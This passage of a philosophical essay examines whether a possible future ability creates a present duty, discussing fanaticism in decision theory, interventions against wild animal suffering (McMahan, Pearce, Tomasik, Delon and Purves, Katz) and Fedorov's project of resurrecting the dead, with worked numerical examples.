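You have swapped a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has one of three unattractive results. It may be reckless, implying that the whole series of swaps is acceptable. It may be timid, implying that at some point no gain, however large, justifies a slightly greater risk. Or it may imply that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

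Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the least bad option. One of his reasons is that people who reject it may have to let minute differences in probability outweigh enormous differences in value. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper gives an example in which someone must prefer a minuscule benefit to a vast one because the minuscule one is very slightly more probable. According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney defends a middle position, on which reason requires neither fanaticism nor its rejection. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that the formal theory of choice is a tool that fails when the values are huge, and that people may then set it aside without being irrational.

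I doubt that philosophers have to settle this before we can assess the argument from ability to duty. Even a fanatic needs to know which of two long shots is more likely to succeed. Wilkinson's theory ranks gambles whose probabilities are given, but "we cannot rule it out" is not a probability. It is equally true of endlessly many conceivable abilities, some of which call for opposite actions. Research on positronium might one day save countless minds, or it might lead to an accident that destroys them, in which case people should leave the subject alone. Without evidence that favours one possibility over the other, we can't use the size of the possible benefit to decide whether to pursue the research.

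There are also too many such proposals to act on. Someone who gives each of a million conceivable abilities a one-in-a-million chance should expect about one to be attainable, but they don't know which. In the example above, each project would use up a hundred years of healthy life and return one.

Gilabert suggests other rules for cases in which we can't assign probabilities. When the stakes are extremely high, we might choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and when they are low, the option whose best outcome is best. These rules work only if something limits which outcomes we consider. If we include every outcome that nobody can rule out, every option might end in the same catastrophe or the same paradise, and we couldn't use either rule to choose between them.

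### Reasons to start early anyway

The simplest reply to both objections is that thinking takes few resources. Although a project that returns one year of healthy life doesn't justify giving up a hundred, it does justify an afternoon of a philosopher's time if that afternoon would otherwise have produced less.

Nordmann's own examples give this reply some support. One was Nick Bostrom's argument, published in 2006, that it is a big assumption to think there will be no human-level artificial intelligence in 2050, so we should consider the possibility that there will be. Nordmann called the prospect incredible and accused Bostrom of treating something unlikely as if it had an even chance of happening, but Bostrom had asked only that people take the possibility seriously. Twenty years later, AI systems are settling famous mathematical problems that people could not, and starting early on the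 ethics looks worthwhile.

Another example was a workshop's remark about devices that let paralysed people spell out words. Their speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, and at that rate of progress they might match natural speech by 2020. They didn't, but in 2023 two research groups reported implants that produced 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. These implants detect attempts to speak, so Nordmann was right that the trend he criticised didn't lead to machines that transmit thoughts. His doubts about a treatment that abolishes ageing and about factories that assemble goods molecule by molecule also still look sound. Some of his doubts have held up better than others, which is a reason to estimate the chances case by case instead of welcoming or banning all speculation.

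The value of keeping options open gives a second reply. Take the billion-year ability again, with p at one in a thousand, and suppose that the full project costs 5,000 years of healthy life. Its expected value is only 1,000, so paying for it now would lose 4,000. But suppose a pilot study costing 10 years would reveal whether the ability is attainable. We would then pay for the full project only in the one case in a thousand where it is worth a million. The expected gain is

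0.001 × (1,000,000 − 5,000) − 10 = 985 years.

Even if the pilot failed to detect an attainable ability nine times in ten, but never gave a false positive, running it would still gain about 90. So it can be right to investigate something that it would be foolish to pursue. This requires an informative pilot, and for many imagined abilities nobody can design one.

Sometimes keeping an option open only requires leaving things alone. In the 1750s, workers at Herculaneum dug up hundreds of papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius had turned to charcoal. People destroyed many of them by trying to cut or peel them open. In 2023, three students used X-ray scans and machine learning to read passages from a scroll that nobody had unrolled. The curators who kept it intact had no idea how anyone would read it, but they still had good reason to keep it, because storing a scroll costs little, no one can replace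 it, and they had good evidence that there was writing inside. Few imagined abilities meet all three conditions.

Finally, moral views and laws can take longer to change than machines. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. The government appointed a committee on the ethics of the technique in 1982, which reported in 1984, and Parliament passed a law in 1990. Nordmann praises ethicists for following close behind each new reproductive technique, but this law came twelve years after the first birth. If an ability might arrive within a decade or two, people who wait for it before discussing it may well be too late. If it is three centuries away, our successors will have plenty of time to discuss it and will know far more about the method than we do.

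## How does the moral argument fare for wild animals and for the dead?

Some people want to end, or at least greatly reduce, the suffering of wild animals, and others want to bring back the dead. Both causes rely heavily on abilities that nobody yet has. When critics point this out, supporters appeal to future science and to what we owe the animals or our ancestors.

### McMahan, Pearce and Tomasik on suffering in nature

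McMahan concluded in his 2010 essay for the National Humanities Center that "we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species". He argued that suffering is bad for an animal whatever causes it, so we have a reason to prevent it, though a weaker one than our reason not to cause it. He conceded that acting now would be unwise. Without predators, plant-eaters might multiply until they starved, which could kill more of them, and more slowly, than predators do.

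Five years later, McMahan answered his critics in *The Moral Problem of Predation*. The ecologist Paul Falkowski had told him that pain is not an ecological issue. McMahan replied that no moral issue is an ecological one, and that ecologists can tell us what an intervention would do but not whether the result would be good. The philosopher Tom Regan had written that wild animals are competent to run their own lives and should be left alone. McMahan answered that a species may be good at surviving while its members are not, since in some species only about 1 per cent of the young reach adulthood. Both replies defend the moral case for intervening, and the reply to Falkowski leaves the question of whether we can do so to ecologists.

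McMahan uses Rutherford's remark that atomic power was moonshine to show that people may one day be able to end predation safely. McMahan says that what seems "forever impossible" may become possible surprisingly soon, so we should decide now whether we would have reason to use such an ability. If we would, we also have reason to develop it sooner.

One mistaken verdict is weak evidence for this, as it was when Peirce cited Comte. McMahan also does not identify anything that ecologists have missed in the way that Rutherford missed the use of neutrons. His better evidence is that some island ecosystems have flourished for long periods without predators that eat conscious animals. These islands show that such ecosystems can exist, but not that anyone could turn the Serengeti into one.

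One of McMahan's examples doesn't depend on any future ability. Only a few hundred Siberian tigers remain, so he presumes that their decline has already done whatever ecological damage it was going to do. People can either let the tigers die out or restore them to their old range, where they would kill many more animals. He thinks the suffering of their prey counts in favour of letting the tigers die out, unless other predators would take their place.

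David Pearce goes much further in BLTC's *Reprogramming Predators*, which he wrote in 2009 and last updated in 2015. He asserts that a living world without suffering is "technically feasible", and concludes that whether to create one is ultimately an ethical choice. This is almost a pure example of the argument from ability to duty. He suggests that people could give lions long-lasting contraceptives and let them die out, or alter their genes and feed them meat grown in factories. People would also have to give zebra and buffalo contraceptives to prevent overpopulation. He thought the expertise to reprogramme predators was probably "a few decades away at most".

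Pearce mentions a Kenyan lioness that adopted at least six baby oryxes between 2002 and 2004. So a lion can protect an oryx, but this one still had to eat meat. He also notes that only about a tenth of the energy at one level of a food chain reaches the next, so an ecosystem has at most five or six levels. From this he infers that computers should be able to manage a wildlife park. But the number of levels is a poor guide to the difficulty, because a park with 200 species has 19,900 pairs of species that might affect each other. Pearce admits that his project is "more of a sketch than a blueprint", which is hard to reconcile with calling it feasible. He seems to mean only that no law of nature forbids it.

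Tomasik is more cautious in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He accepts that people can't yet solve the problem of wild animals' suffering without risking disaster, and he wants activists to spread concern for these animals instead of redesigning ecosystems. He worries that our descendants will multiply the suffering by making Mars habitable for wildlife, sending life to other planets or running simulations so detailed that the animals in them suffer. They could avoid this by not doing these things, so this part of his case doesn't require anyone to find a way to reduce suffering in nature. But the concern activists spread today would have to last long enough to influence our descendants, and whether it would is also hard to predict.

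In the meantime, McMahan would speed up the science that could end predation, while Tomasik thinks it may be better to delay very powerful technologies until people have the institutions and wisdom to control them.

### How much do they agree about the "ought"?

Writers on both sides of this debate accept that people have a duty to prevent suffering in the wild if they can do so without making matters worse, but some people outside it do not. Sandler and Palmer (2025), in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications*, describe critics who think that we owe wild animals little more than not harming them. Others regard wild animals as independent communities that people have no right to reorganise.

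Even those who accept the duty can mean different things by "worse". Suppose paving a meadow prevents the birth of a million mice. Tomasik believes that most wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, so he might count this as an improvement. For McMahan, an early death is bad partly because it deprives an animal of good experiences, so he would want to know whether the mice would have had good lives. A conservationist would count the loss of the meadow itself as bad.

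The facts about animals' lives are uncertain too. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published what looked like a proof that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature, but in 2019 he and Zach Groff found an error in it. Sandler and Palmer note that anyone who believes that wild lives are mostly bad, that nobody can improve them and that welfare outweighs everything else would seem to have to welcome the collapse in the number of wild vertebrates over the past fifty years. So people agree less about the "ought" than the shared wording suggests, and they may not notice this until somebody proposes an actual intervention.

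### Why large interventions are hard to predict

In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, Delon and Purves see no reason to believe that large interventions would reduce suffering, now or in the foreseeable future.

One of their two test cases is Pearce's plan. The other is a proposal by the philosopher Kyle Johannsen to help species that produce many young, most of which soon die. In a study of wall lizards, only 48 of 194 young reached maturity. Johannsen suggests making such species less fertile with a gene drive, a piece of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so that nearly all offspring inherit it instead of half. If a share q of the relevant chromosomes lack the drive in one generation, then only about q² lack it in the next. A drive that starts on 1 per cent of them would be on

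1 − 0.99^(2⁸) ≈ 92 per cent

after eight generations. This ignores natural selection, which would work against a gene that reduces the number of offspring.

Delon and Purves therefore argue that nobody can predict how a method would change the total amount of suffering, not that nobody knows a method. An ecosystem can absorb some disturbance and then shift abruptly to a different state. Such a shift is less likely if several species perform the same function, but altering predators or their prey tends to remove that backup. Climate change makes prediction harder still, partly because its course depends on what people decide to do.

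A simple model that the mathematician Vito Volterra studied in the 1920s shows how an intervention can go wrong. Let N be the number of prey and P the number of predators. The prey grow at a rate r and get eaten, while the predators grow by eating prey and die at a rate m:

dN/dt = rN − aNP
dP/dt = baNP − mP

The populations are in balance when N = m/(ba) and P = r/a. Now suppose that a poison kills both species at an extra rate δ. The new balance is

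N = (m + δ)/(ba), P = (r − δ)/a.

If r is 0.5 a year, m is 0.2 and δ is 0.1, there are 20 per cent fewer predators but 50 per cent more prey. Predators kill prey in proportion to NP, which is now 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times what it was, so somebody who used the poison to reduce predation would have increased it by a fifth. Something similar happened in California in the 1940s, when DDT killed the ladybirds that had been controlling an insect pest of citrus trees, and the pest came back in large numbers.

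The model also shows that a simple theory can sometimes predict a surprising result. Delon and Purves mention Volterra's finding as one that holds under many assumptions, and they think such findings could help. But a model general enough to apply everywhere is usually too crude to predict what will happen in a particular forest, and nobody has yet included the animals' well-being in such a model.

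As an argument about the present, this is much better than the argument from no known method. It applies even to methods that nobody has thought of, if they work by changing whole populations, so inventing a better contraceptive would not answer it. Its weakness is the phrase "foreseeable future". The main reason to expect prediction to remain infeasible is that ecologists don't have adequate models yet, which is the argument from no known method applied to prediction. Very few people have tried to model the welfare of wild animals, so their lack of success is weak evidence about what a serious effort would achieve.

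Delon and Purves recognise part of this. They are tempted to think that more research would not help much either, but they leave open whether anyone can build the models. At one point they claim that interventions are as likely to increase suffering as to reduce it. That doesn't follow from their argument, because odds can be unknown without being even.

### Replies and recent proposals

Catia Faria argues in *Animal Ethics in the Wild* (2022) that the fundamental question is whether we have reason to develop better ways of helping wild animals, not which ways already exist. She says that what is feasible depends partly on whether people try. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats today's inability as permanent, but it would not persuade someone who doubts that trying would help.

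Katz (2025) gives a more detailed answer in *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management*. Critics often cite people's dismal record of interfering with nature. Katz replies that earlier interventions were never meant to improve animals' welfare, and that nobody knows how they affected it. This removes one reason for pessimism without giving one for optimism. He also acknowledges that people don't know which animals can suffer, or how to compare the suffering of a deer with that of a fish.

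Katz's proposal is to give extra weight to damage that nobody can undo, such as the extinction of a species that might have been useful later. He calculates the value of an intervention as

W − λ × (irreversibility premium),

where W is the expected gain in welfare, λ is the risk of irreversible change, and the premium is the value of the options that people would lose. Suppose that getting rid of an important predator would bring a gain of 100, with a 10 per cent risk of losing options worth 2,000. The result is −100. A vaccine with a gain of only 10 and a risk of one in a thousand scores 8. Nobody has real figures to put into the formula, but it explains why a modest project can be better than a grand one.

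On these grounds Katz rules out eradicating most predators, or altering whole ecosystems with gene drives, for the foreseeable future. He would start with the most painful diseases, and with parasites such as the warble fly, which burrows under the skin of deer and seems to matter little to other species. He also favours trials in cities and on islands, where mistakes would spread less. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) makes a very similar case. According to Faunalytics' summary, *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?*, the article adds a second reason to avoid disturbing ecosystems, which is that disturbed ones tend to fill up with animals that breed fast and die young.

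Despite the opposite titles of their papers, Delon and Purves disagree little with Katz about what to do in practice. They too accept small interventions, and they recommend testing larger ones piece by piece and adjusting them as results come in. But they doubt that any collection of local successes could solve a global problem, whereas Katz thinks experiments on islands would help people build the models they now lack.

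Some of this work has already happened for other reasons. In 1978 Swiss scientists began leaving out chicken heads containing rabies vaccine for foxes to eat. Similar campaigns have since eliminated fox rabies from most of western Europe, and Katz describes the ecological effects of such vaccination as relatively mild. Governments have also cleared the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living mammals, from large areas by releasing huge numbers of sterile males. These mate with wild females but produce no young. Suppose there are nine million sterile males and one million wild ones, and that the fly would otherwise multiply fivefold in each generation. Only a tenth of the matings produce young, so the number of wild males halves to 500,000. If the releases continue at the same level, it falls to about 132,000 in the next generation, then 9,500, then 50, and then the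 fly disappears. The programme had driven the fly back to Panama by 2006, though it has since spread north again into Mexico.

These campaigns show that people can deliberately remove a cause of suffering from the wild over a vast area, but not that doing so reduced suffering overall. Fox numbers in Switzerland rose about fourfold after the mid-1980s, and a dangerous tapeworm that foxes carry became more common in people. Deer multiplied in Texas once the screwworm was gone. Nobody has worked out whether the extra animals had good lives or how the extra foxes affected the voles they ate.

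### Raising the dead as a common task

The Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) thought that people had a duty to bring back everyone who had ever died. Followers published his writings after his death as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. He argued that we owe our lives to our ancestors, and that a generation that enjoys its inheritance while leaving them dead behaves like an ungrateful child. He thought prayer would not be enough, and that people would have to stop fighting each other, learn to control nature and use science to reassemble the scattered particles of the dead. Each generation would restore its parents, who would help to restore theirs, and people would settle other planets to make room for everyone.

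Fedorov looked for signs that the work had begun. In 1891, a year of famine in Russia, he read that Americans were trying to make rain with explosives, and he took this as evidence that armies could turn from killing people to regulating the weather. The trials never showed convincingly that explosions cause rain.

Alexey Turchin and Maxim Chernyakov update the project in *Classification of Approaches to Technological Resurrection*. They start from the idea that nobody has proved death irreversible, and they list methods that known science doesn't rule out. The best known is cryonics, storing a body or brain at very low temperature in the hope that future doctors can revive the person. Another is to collect enough data about someone for a future AI to reconstruct them. More speculative methods include simulating every possible person and obtaining information directly from the past.

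Most of these methods require civilisation to survive, become enormously more capable and care enough about the dead to spend resources on them. Reconstruction also requires that someone with the right memories and character be the original person and not merely a copy. Otherwise the project might create happy people without doing anything for our ancestors.

Turchin and Chernyakov think some form of resurrection is inevitable if technology keeps advancing on a large scale, because there are so many approaches. But methods that depend on the same conditions can all fail together. If every method requires the same condition, and that condition has only a 1 per cent chance of being met, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 1 per cent.

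### A missing method or lost information?

Fedorov thought of the dead as scattered matter, but matter is easy to replace. One carbon atom is as good as another of the same kind, and people replace many of their atoms while they are alive. The harder task in bringing back a woman who died in 1826 would be finding out how her atoms were arranged, above all in the connections between her brain cells, which seem to hold most of a person's memories.

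The known laws of physics appear to leave some hope for the dead. They are reversible, meaning that a complete description of everything today would determine what things were like in 1826. When somebody burns a letter, the exact motions of the smoke, ash and light still determine, in principle, what was written in it.

Nobody can collect that information, however. A molecule of air travels roughly 350 times its own radius between collisions, so a tiny error in its direction grows about 350-fold at each collision. Since

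350¹² ≈ 3 × 10³⁰,

an error of one part in 10³⁰ becomes complete ignorance after 12 collisions, or about two billionths of a second. Some of the evidence has also left the Earth. As a body decays, its energy eventually escapes into space as more than 10²⁸ particles of infrared light. Those that left in 1826 are now 200 light years away, and no one can overtake them, because nothing travels faster than light.

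Some information about the dead does survive, usually because there were many copies. Nearly every cell in the body contains the same DNA, and scientists have read the genomes of Neanderthals who died tens of thousands of years ago. But a genome would at best produce an identical twin with none of the dead person's memories. Those were stored in the wiring of the brain, of which there was only one copy.

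It is tempting to fill the gaps by guessing. If a future AI used every letter, portrait and scrap of DNA and was still missing 1,000 yes-or-no facts about the woman, there would be

2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹

possible versions of her. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could create them all. Someone guessing the combination of a safe at least knows when the door opens, but nothing would show that the right woman had come back. A defender could say that a near match is good enough, since people forget a thousand facts and remain themselves. That may be true of someone who left a detailed diary. But a brain has something like 10¹⁴ connections, and most of the roughly 110 billion people who have died left no record at all, not even a name.

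So for nearly all the ancestors Fedorov wanted to resurrect, the main obstacle is lost information, not a missing method. A better way of building brains would not help somebody who doesn't know which brain to build. There is no more reason to expect physicists to find a way to recover that information by looking into the past than to expect any other discovery people might hope for.

Cryonics is different, because a brain frozen soon after death may still contain the information. Researchers have preserved a pig's brain so well that its wiring was visible under an electron microscope, though the chemicals they used made revival by any known means impossible. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota reported storing rats' kidneys at very low temperature for up to 100 days, then warming and successfully transplanting them. Although kidneys don't hold memories, these results make it reasonable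 to ask whether reviving the few hundred people in storage requires only a method we don't yet have. The same results don't help anyone whose brain has already decayed.

### What partial success does for a duty

People who want to help wild animals can study what happened to the foxes, measure what nobody measured at the time and try something slightly different on an island. They would learn more from each trial about the chance of success, which affects the expected value of any larger project. Since they are able to take this next step, the principle that "ought" implies "can" does not rule out a duty to take it.

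That duty does not automatically extend to ending predation. Success with one vaccine is good evidence that other vaccines are possible, but much weaker evidence that lions could be made to eat plants. Sandler and Palmer doubt that anyone could redesign nature gradually, because in a working ecosystem almost every gain for some animals is a loss for others. They suspect the result would resemble an enormous zoo. If they are right, people could keep succeeding with small projects without getting closer to Pearce's goal.

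Nobody has had even a small success in bringing back the long dead. No one has restored a single memory from a decayed brain, or knows of an experiment that would be a first step towards doing so. Many people might agree that we should bring back our ancestors if we could and if they would want it, but nobody can act on that agreement. The number of lives at stake is also not evidence that someone can recover the information needed to bring them back.

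Someone who takes Fedorov's duty seriously would do better to think about people who are still alive, because their memories still exist and can be recorded with little effort. The recordings may never bring anyone back, but these people's grandchildren will probably be glad to have them. Fedorov, who was a librarian in Moscow for more than twenty years, regarded libraries and museums as part of the common task.
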